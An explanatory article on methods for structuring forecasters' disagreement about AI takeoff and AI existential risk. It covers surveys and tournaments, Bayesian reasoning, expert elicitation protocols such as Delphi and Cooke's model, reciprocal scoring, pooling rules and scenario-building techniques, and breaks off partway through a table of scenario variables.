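# Methods for structuring disagreement among forecasters about AI takeoff and AI risk

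## What forecasters of advanced AI disagree about

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) give probabilities of disaster that differ by a factor of more than 100. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group concerned about AI risk and a group sceptical of it. The concerned group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group with 0.12%. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects; the institute's question covered extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Estimates also differed in an earlier tournament, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions)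 put it at 0.38%.

Methods for structuring disagreement break down the gap between two forecasts so that each side can find the assumptions behind the other's estimate. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it lasts months and slow if it lasts many years. A scenario is a description of a course of events and its assumptions, with or without a probability.

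AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records two conflicting ways of defining takeoff speed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called it slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Two people can therefore both predict a slow takeoff when one means a century and the other means a few years.

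### Five kinds of disagreement

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sorts the premises behind an opinion into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. People can disagree about any of these, and each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy.

Forecasters can seem to disagree when they are predicting different things. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They conclude that a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at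 human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The two can resolve this kind of dispute only by saying what would count as the event each is predicting. Once they do, they may find that they agree, or that they disagree about something other than definitions.

Forecasters need measurements to settle disputes about present facts, such as how much AI already speeds up AI research. In a comment on the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a member of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimated that the systems then in use sped up this research by less than 50% overall. Impressions of such gains are unreliable. In a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025 but believed they had worked 20% faster.

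A forecast is a factual claim about the future. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, leaving time for safety measures, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Evidence settles such disputes as it accumulates, but for a question about 2100, most of it will come too late to be useful.

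LeCun and Yampolskiy also disagree about causes. LeCun believes that a wide distribution of good AI systems would make failures recoverable, while Yampolskiy believes that an existential failure allows no second chance. Research and well-chosen tests can narrow a causal dispute before the predicted event happens, if someone finds a smaller case in which the same mechanism would appear.

Other disagreements are about values. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Part of their dispute is causal, since Dalio doubts that the gains will spread or that displacement will correct itself. But they also differ on whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action on behalf of those it harms, which labour statistics cannot settle. For disagreements about values, Koçak and colleagues propose negotiation, or reframing the issue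 in terms of values that the other side holds.

Koçak and colleagues applied the scheme to several hundred podcast interviews and found that disputes about existential risk were mostly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts. The scheme sorts what people say, which may differ from their private reasons. If the finding is right, better data about current systems will not resolve the disagreement unless the two sides also agree on what the data would mean.

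### Three disputes and three camps

Sarma and colleagues trace most of the spread in AGI forecasts to three questions. Their review needs some caution, because language models drafted most of its text, which the human researchers then checked and revised. The review still attaches two different definitions to the 2047 survey date. In one place it uses the "every task" definition, and in another it mistakenly uses a much weaker one from an older survey, AI that does most professions as well as a typical person. A person's own writing is a better source for their position than the review's description of it.

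The first disagreement is about whether current methods will scale. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which each doubling of an input such as computing power cuts a model's prediction error by about the same fraction. These laws have held across several orders of magnitude, and optimists see no principled reason for them to stop. Critics reply that lower error does not necessarily lead to general intelligence. LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. In a stronger version of the objection, current systems also cannot invent the designs that would replace them, so humans would have to do it. To help resolve this, Sarma and colleagues would test whether systems from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle tasks unlike anything in their training. Higher benchmark scores alone would be weak evidence, since both sides expect them.

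Forecasters also disagree about how fast capable AI would spread through the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Those who expect rapid change think that sufficiently capable systems could clear the obstacles to their own adoption, while those who expect slow change point to regulation, liability, reorganisation and the need to build physical things. Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about jobs, adds the price of the models and the ability of firms and workers to adapt. Present statistics are not enough to decide between the two views, because a small economic effect so far is consistent with slow diffusion but also resembles the early years of electricity.

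The last disagreement is about the speed of takeoff. Once AI does much of the work in AI research, better systems might build still better ones and compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Christiano instead expects AI to speed up research modestly before it does so dramatically, and expects people to see it happening. Others expect hardware, data or diminishing returns to slow progress, so superintelligence could arrive a decade or more after AI research is automated.

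The share of AI research that AI performs would be the most direct evidence, but the laboratories hold the best records of it. More automation may also only keep progress at its existing pace. Observers also interpret the same facts differently. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, and others who saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

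From the answers to these questions Sarma and colleagues build three camps, one of them with two wings.

| Camp | Will current methods reach AGI? | Spread through the economy | Takeoff | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Yes, with incremental improvements | Probably rapid | Compressed by AI-driven research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | Only with some new designs | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s |
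| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | No | Not stated | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | Perhaps, and perhaps soon | Slow | May happen in laboratories without quick effects outside | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues place Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, among the scaling maximalists because he said in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. They also place *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* in this camp. LeCun represents the paradigm shift camp. He has said human-level AI will take "several years if not a decade", with a real chance of much longer. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is towards the sceptical end of that camp. The economic sceptics include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan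 says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

The camps are ideal types, and they can overlap. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2029 and slow economic change afterwards would belong to both the first and the last. Camps can also agree more than their labels suggest. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines strong AGI as, in effect, "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans. The shared account is that, until such systems exist, AI will remain mostly a tool, research will speed up without exploding, and adoption will be fairly gradual. The two sides still disagree about how soon strong AGI will come, if it does, and what it would do.

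### Probability, odds and Bayes' rule

A probability is a number between 0 (impossible) and 1 (certain); 20% is 0.2. For an event that can happen only once it expresses a degree of confidence, since nobody can rerun the century and count. Odds express the same confidence as a ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The concerned group's probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and the sceptical group's 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832. The concerned group's odds are therefore about 208 times the sceptical group's.

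The conditional probability P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B has happened, and equals P(A and B) / P(B). METR (2025) reported forecasts of a three-fold acceleration in AI progress, made first without conditions and then assuming that a panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers. Under that assumption, experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more doubtful. Their different probabilities reflect a causal disagreement, because they assumed the same event and disagreed about its consequences.

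Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a probability when evidence arrives. In terms of odds it is a multiplication:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety testers publish an alarming result that both groups think is three times as likely in a world on course for catastrophe as in one that is not. The concerned group's odds rise from 1:4 (20%) to 3:4 (43%), and the sceptics' from 1:832 (0.12%) to 3:832 (0.36%). Both groups have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them, in percentage points, has more than doubled. It would take five independent results of this kind to bring the sceptics to 23%, slightly above the concerned group's starting point.

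Starting points matter a great deal. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical probabilities must hold the same probabilities now if their current probabilities and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting points is problematic. AI forecasters plainly do not meet it, so the theorem does not rule out lasting disagreement among them.

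Most forecasts depend on several events in sequence, which can be drawn as a Bayesian network. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each event has a probability given its direct causes. A simple example, again with invented numbers, has three events: AI automates AI research, a fast takeoff follows, and humans lose control. One forecaster gives the automation of research an 80% chance. She gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance if AI automates research and zero if it does not, and loss of control a 30% chance after a fast takeoff and 2% otherwise. The probability of a fast takeoff is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability that humans lose control is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.132, or about 13%. Her colleague shares her other estimates but thinks a fast takeoff is only 5% likely even if AI automates research, so his probability that humans lose control is about 3%.

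### Explicit and contestable disagreement

The network shows that the two forecasters agree about the danger of a fast takeoff and disagree about whether one would occur. Had they exchanged only their totals, they could have argued for months about whether AI is dangerous. Their disagreement is explicit because they have written down the premises and numbers behind it. It is also contestable, because a critic can challenge one part and see how the conclusion changes. A critic can also challenge the layout. The diagram has no arrow from automated research straight to loss of control, which implies that automation is dangerous only through a fast takeoff, and a third forecaster might well object to that.

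A map of disagreement can be useful even if it brings no one closer to agreement. Its readers include officials and members of the public who have not made up their minds, and Koçak and colleagues are more concerned with these readers than with the people in the dispute. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values, because a government can fund research on a causal question but has to make a political choice about a question of value. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise treats visible differences in values as preferable to a forced consensus.

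The disputants may also benefit, though they seldom switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports the experience of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and about 41% found the matter too complicated for either answer. One scholar in the last group said the studies had shown when a collaborator's intuition held and when the scholar's own did.

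## Collecting probabilities from experts

Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining probabilities and reasons from experts and combining them. Researchers fix the procedure because small changes to it can alter the answers. In a survey of the public about human extinction, people who answered in odds gave risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. When a reader raised this result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee's personal opinion was that the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters.

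The main protocols are Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's classical model. Delphi tends to reduce disagreement, while IDEA records it. Analysts who use Cooke's model give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed Delphi in the 1950s to draw on a group's knowledge without letting its most senior or talkative members dominate. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, usually with the median, the range of the middle half of the answers, and the arguments on each side. The experts revise their answers, and those who stay far from the median explain why. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the facilitator reports the final median.

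In a Delphi survey, experts' answers usually move closer together from one round to the next. Some experts move because they have read a good argument, others because they dislike being the odd one out. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, sees a group median of 5% and moves to 2%. Unless she writes down what changed her mind, nobody can tell whether she learned something or deferred to the group. If she deferred, the last round contains less information than the first, because it hides a disagreement that still exists. Anyone who uses Delphi on AI risk should therefore publish the first-round answers too.

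IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe it as a modified form of Delphi in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and use it in their risk models because historical data are scarce. The experts first research the question and answer it alone. They then see each other's anonymised answers and discuss them to share evidence and check whether they all understood the question the same way, but they don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these, usually by taking a simple average.

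For a quantity, such as the length of takeoff in months, the facilitator asks each expert four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The limits come first because experts who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it and give ranges that are too narrow. The last answer lets an analyst put everyone's ranges on the same footing. Suppose an expert answers 6 months, 60 months and 18 months, with 70% confidence. To turn this into a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each limit by 90/70:

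lower limit = 18 − (18 − 6) × 90/70 ≈ 3 months

upper limit = 18 + (60 − 18) × 90/70 = 72 months

This stretching is a convenience that can go wrong. If the expert had been only 50% confident, the lower limit would have been below zero. For the probability of a single event, the facilitator skips the confidence question and asks only for a lowest, a highest and a best value.

Ranges let a reader tell disagreement from uncertainty. If one expert's 90% range for takeoff is 3 to 72 months and another's is 48 to 240 months, both allow for a takeoff of 60 months, and they may only be unsure. If the ranges are 3 to 12 months and 48 to 240 months, the experts disagree, because each gives at most a 10% chance to the other's range.

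### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a protocol that weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. Each expert answers these alongside the questions of interest, and both sets come from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers will fall into the respective bins.

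The analyst measures the distance between the expected shares p and the observed shares s over N questions:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p)), with three degrees of freedom

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. With 20 questions, an expert gets a perfect score of 1 if the numbers of true answers in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1. For an overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, the counts might be 4, 6, 6 and 4. Eight of the 20 answers then lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, when about two should. In this case I is 0.311, so 2N × I is 12.4, and the calibration score is about 0.006.

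Each expert also receives an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so that nobody can do well by giving ranges wide enough to cover everything. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so calibration mostly determines the weights. The overconfident expert above would have almost no influence on the result, regardless of seniority.

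Analysts lack good calibration questions for AI takeoff, because such questions should draw on the same knowledge as the question of interest and there are no past takeoffs to ask about. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's weaknesses. Analysts could instead ask about next year's benchmark scores or spending on chips, but a forecaster might be very good at extending such trends and still be wrong about whether automated research would lead to an explosive acceleration. Forecasters who disagree about AI risk may also give the same answers to these questions, in which case Cooke's weights could not separate them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage quoted by a commenter under the institute's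 announcement.

Small probabilities are also hard to check against outcomes. Over 500 similar and independent questions, an expert who always answers 0.12% should expect less than one event, and an expert who always answers 1% should expect five. It would take hundreds of questions to show which expert is better calibrated, and nobody has hundreds of comparable questions about AI catastrophes.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

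Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters when the true answer will not be known for decades. In the method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), an organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. The organiser pays each forecaster more the closer their answer is to the other team's median. Both teams can therefore receive their scores within days, even on a question about 2100. The proposal *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls such measures a "silver standard" and advises treating them warily, as imperfect proxies for accuracy.

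The method depends on an argument about what a sensible forecaster would do. In an example from *Reciprocal Scoring*, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changed their answer alone would lose the prize. But if the other two know that one of the three always does the serious work, and they expect serious work to lead everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing the work as well.

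A small model makes the argument more general. A forecaster chooses a forecast f and has the utility

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − C(e)

where θ is the truth, m is the average of the other forecasts, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of m) / (α + π)

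If a forecaster thinks the other forecasters are unbiased, her best guess about their average is the same as her best guess about the truth. She therefore reports what she believes, and a larger prize gives her a reason to work harder on her forecast.

The formula also shows why reciprocal scoring may reward conformity. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 5%, expects the others to average 1%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Her best report is (5% + 3 × 1%) / 4 = 2%, which hides most of her disagreement. If everyone reasons this way, the group can keep an error that many members have noticed.

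Karger and colleagues reply that a forecaster has little reason to expect bias from people with excellent track records. This argument is persuasive for the kinds of question on which those people earned their records, but much less so for AI risk, where many concerned forecasters think the sceptics are making a systematic mistake, and vice versa.

A forecaster might also ignore something she knows because she doubts that the other team knows it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Organisers can discourage laziness by requiring visible contributions to the discussion and having outside judges reward good explanations. They can make collusion harder by keeping team membership anonymous or using more than two teams.

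In their main experiment, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 online participants ten questions about subjects such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all of which resolved in less than four weeks. Some participants competed for a prize by getting close to the true outcome, others by getting close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a control group entered a random draw. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the outcome group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the outcome group did slightly better than the reciprocal group. The experiment is good evidence that people try as hard under reciprocal scoring as under ordinary scoring, at least when the panel is well informed, but it has little bearing on questions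 where the panel may be wrong.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of total deaths were less accurate. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 deaths were recorded. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost three times as many deaths had been recorded by the end of September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, for various reasons, and estimated the average difference at about 15%. This misreporting seems to have had only a modest effect on these forecasts.

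### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. In an account written with the institute, Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts but tabulates answers from 88 superforecasters, so the first two numbers are probably swapped. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 answered as AI experts. In *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers asked for volunteers who could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks.

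Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth and final stage each team read another team's reasoning. Each team wrote a summary of the main arguments behind its members' forecasts.

The institute paid for accuracy on nearer questions, for reciprocal scores on questions beyond 2030, and for explanations that persuaded others. *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers whether the forecasters had a reason to give low numbers, since nobody can collect a prize after human extinction. It answers that most of the money rewarded other things, such as good arguments and correct guesses about what other people would predict.

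The table gives the median forecasts Hadshar reports. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
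| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about 8 times for 2100. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. But the smallest numbers deserve little trust. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

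After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The supposition removed disagreement about whether AGI would arrive by 2070, but the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI, though the comparison is rough because the later question did not require AI to be the cause of the extinction.

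Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. As support, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run.

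Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by the time it arrived. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the effort too thinly over 59 questions. He would have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But a better format might not have helped much. In the interview, Karger estimates that participants in the institute's later adversarial collaboration spent 50 to 100 hours on AI risk alone, and they hardly converged either.

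The choice of experts probably affected the results as well. A commenter on the announcement gives the dropout rate as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another quotes the institute's finding that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long taken an interest in existential risk. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a small fraction of the participants. The expert medians therefore reflect the views of the people who volunteered, who may have been more worried than their colleagues, rather than those of the profession as a whole.

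The forecasters with the highest reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. The top fifth of superforecasters put it at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. If people who predict others' forecasts well also predict the world well, the lower numbers deserve more weight. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that they did no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasting with each other for years, so the scores may partly measure how well people know that community.

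In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate with their beliefs about existential risk. An analyst who followed Cooke and gave more weight to the more accurate participants would therefore have no clear reason to move towards either side.

The tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and one round of forecasts cannot show how opinion changes as AI systems improve. Karger compares the problem to inflation, for which the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected expectations regularly since the 1960s. According to *About FRI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's work now includes standing panels of experts and skilled forecasters. One, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry about once a month, with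 superforecasters for comparison.

When the same experts answer each time, a reader can tell that a change in the results comes from experts changing their minds, not from a change in who answered. The spread of the answers matters as much as the median because it shows whether there is a disagreement to explain. A median of 5% could come from a hundred experts who all think the risk is about 5%, or from a panel in which half the members say less than 1% and nearly everyone else says more than 20%.

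### Pooling the answers

Pooling combines several forecasts into a single number by a stated rule, such as taking the median. It often improves accuracy because errors in different directions cancel out. In the tournament, the median forecast on questions that had come due was about one standard deviation better than the typical individual's, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The improvement is less certain when forecasters fall into two camps and one of them is wrong.

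The most familiar rule is the weighted average, in which the weights add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's probability was 20% and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. Their equally weighted average is 10.06%.

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the n forecasters' odds together and taking the nth root:

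pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

As decimals, the two groups' odds are 0.25 and about 0.0012. Their product is about 0.0003, and its square root is about 0.0173. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.0173 / 1.0173, or about 1.7%.

The same forecasts give answers that differ sixfold depending on the rule. An official who would pay for a safeguard against any risk above 5% would buy it under one rule but not the other.

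The average suits someone who thinks that one of the two groups has the right model of the world but has no idea which. For that person, there is a 50% chance that the risk is 20%, which alone makes the total risk at least 10%. But the average barely depends on the sceptics' estimate. If they lowered it tenfold, to 0.012%, the average would still be about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds would fall to about 0.5%. This sensitivity is an advantage only if the sceptics can tell 0.12% from 0.012%, and the survey that compared odds with percentages gives some reason to doubt that they can. A single answer of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasters answer.

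The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of being consistent with Bayes' rule. In the earlier example, an alarming test result triples each group's odds. The geometric mean gives 4.9% whether the groups update before an analyst pools their forecasts or the analyst pools first and then updates the pooled forecast. The average gives 21.6% if the groups update first and 25.1% if the analyst pools first.

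The tournament's organisers reported medians, which one extreme answer cannot distort. When forecasters fall into two camps, though, the median depends heavily on how many are recruited from each. If 60 of 100 forecasters say 0.12% and 40 say 20%, the median is 0.12%. Replacing 11 of the sceptics with concerned forecasters raises it to 20%.

Every pooling rule involves a judgement about how much weight each camp deserves, including a rule that weights them equally. The pooled figure may also match nobody's opinion. The concerned group would consider both 1.7% and 10% far too low, while the sceptics would consider both far too high. A reader who sees only the pooled number cannot tell that there were two groups, or what evidence might change either group's mind.

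## Building a shared set of scenarios

A forecaster who gives a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe and one who gives 20% may be picturing different futures. A shared set of scenarios gives them the same futures to argue about. Each scenario describes the same variables, so a reader can see how they differ. Each forecaster can then say how likely each scenario is and what would follow from it.

### Three ways to build a set

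The simplest method is to pick two uncertain variables and cross them. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) crosses the advance of AI with the readiness of workers to produce four futures for 2030. In one of them, Supercharged Progress, AI advances exponentially and most people are ready to use it. Four futures are easy to remember, but the grid has no place for a third variable, so a critic who thinks the future of jobs depends mainly on regulation cannot use it to show where she disagrees.

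Morphological analysis can handle more variables. The analyst lists the variables and the possible states of each, forms every combination of states, and removes those whose states cannot occur together. Three yes/no variables have 2³ = 8 combinations, and nine have 2⁹ = 512. The analyst does not have to check all 512 individually, because one impossible pair of states rules out every combination that contains it, which is a quarter of the total. However, the analyst can only mark a pair as possible or impossible, and so cannot record that rivalry between great powers makes a safety treaty less likely but not impossible.

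Cross-impact balance uses scores instead. Experts judge how strongly each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, for example on a scale from −3 to +3. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, apply the method to Germany's energy transition, with a language model standing in for the experts. For a given scenario, the total for state l of variable j is

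θⱼ(l) = Σ Cᵢ→ⱼ(zᵢ, l), summed over every other variable i

where zᵢ is the state of variable i in that scenario and C is the score. The scenario is consistent if every variable is in the state with the highest total, or tied for it.

This invented example has three variables: whether AI automates AI research, whether rivalry between the United States and China is intense or mild, and whether the two countries sign a safety agreement. Each number is the effect of the row's state on the column's state. The effect on the opposite column state is the same number with the sign reversed, so automated research has an effect of +2 on intense rivalry and −2 on mild rivalry.

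| Effect of | on automated research | on intense rivalry | on a signed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | – | +2 | +1 |
| Human-led research | – | −2 | −2 |
| Intense rivalry | +2 | – | −2 |
| Mild rivalry | −2 | – | +1 |
| Signed agreement | −1 | −1 | – |
| No agreement | +1 | +1 | – |

A positive total means that the state at the top of the column wins, and a negative total means that its opposite wins. Take the scenario with automated research, intense rivalry and no agreement. Automated research gets +2 from the rivalry and +1 from the lack of an agreement, so it wins with +3. Intense rivalry also wins with +3. A signed agreement gets +1 from automated research and −2 from the rivalry, which makes −1, so "no agreement" wins. All three chosen states win, and the scenario is consistent. The same sums for all eight scenarios are:

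| Research | Rivalry | Agreement | Total for automated | Total for intense | Total for signed | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Intense | Signed | +1 | +1 | −1 | No |
| Automated | Intense | None | +3 | +3 | −1 | Yes |
| Automated | Mild | Signed | −3 | +1 | +2 | No |
| Automated | Mild | None | −1 | +3 | +2 | No |
| Human-led | Intense | Signed | +1 | −3 | −4 | No |
| Human-led | Intense | None | +3 | −1 | −4 | No |
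| Human-led | Mild | Signed | −3 | −3 | −1 | No |
| Human-led | Mild | None | −1 | −1 | −1 | Yes |

The two remaining scenarios are a race without an agreement and a calm world in which people still lead AI research and nobody sees a need for an agreement.

Suppose a critic argues that automated research would frighten governments into negotiating, and raises its score for a signed agreement from +1 to +3. In the race, the total for a signed agreement becomes 3 − 2 = +1. The race with an agreement, whose other totals were already positive, therefore replaces the race without one. The quiet world survives because it contains no automated research. The two scenarios with automated research and mild rivalry still fail because intense rivalry wins in both. At a score of +2, the total would be zero and both versions of the race would survive. The critic and the original experts can therefore trace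 their dispute about treaties to the score for how strongly automated research promotes a signed agreement.

Real applications are much larger. Ross and Ross use 15 variables with three states each, which gives about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 scores. To measure a scenario's robustness, they vary the scores at random, making larger changes where confidence is low, and calculate the share of runs in which the scenario stays consistent. They also warn that a consistent scenario may not make a coherent story. One reason is that the method adds the scores together, so experts cannot record an effect that two developments would have only in combination.

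### The Centre for Future Generations' set

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) used morphological analysis to build the five scenarios in *Advanced AI* for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. They worked on the scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and released them in July. They wanted to help policymakers test decisions against several futures, and they do not predict which will happen.

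The team began with 25 variables that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible, and gave each a yes-or-no definition.

| Variable | "Yes" means |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs |
| Automated AI research | AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, whether or not anyone uses it that way |
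| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people |
| Scalable alignment | A known method makes AI share its developer's goals even when humans can no longer judge its work |
| Narrow American lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors |
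| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched very large projects to win the race |
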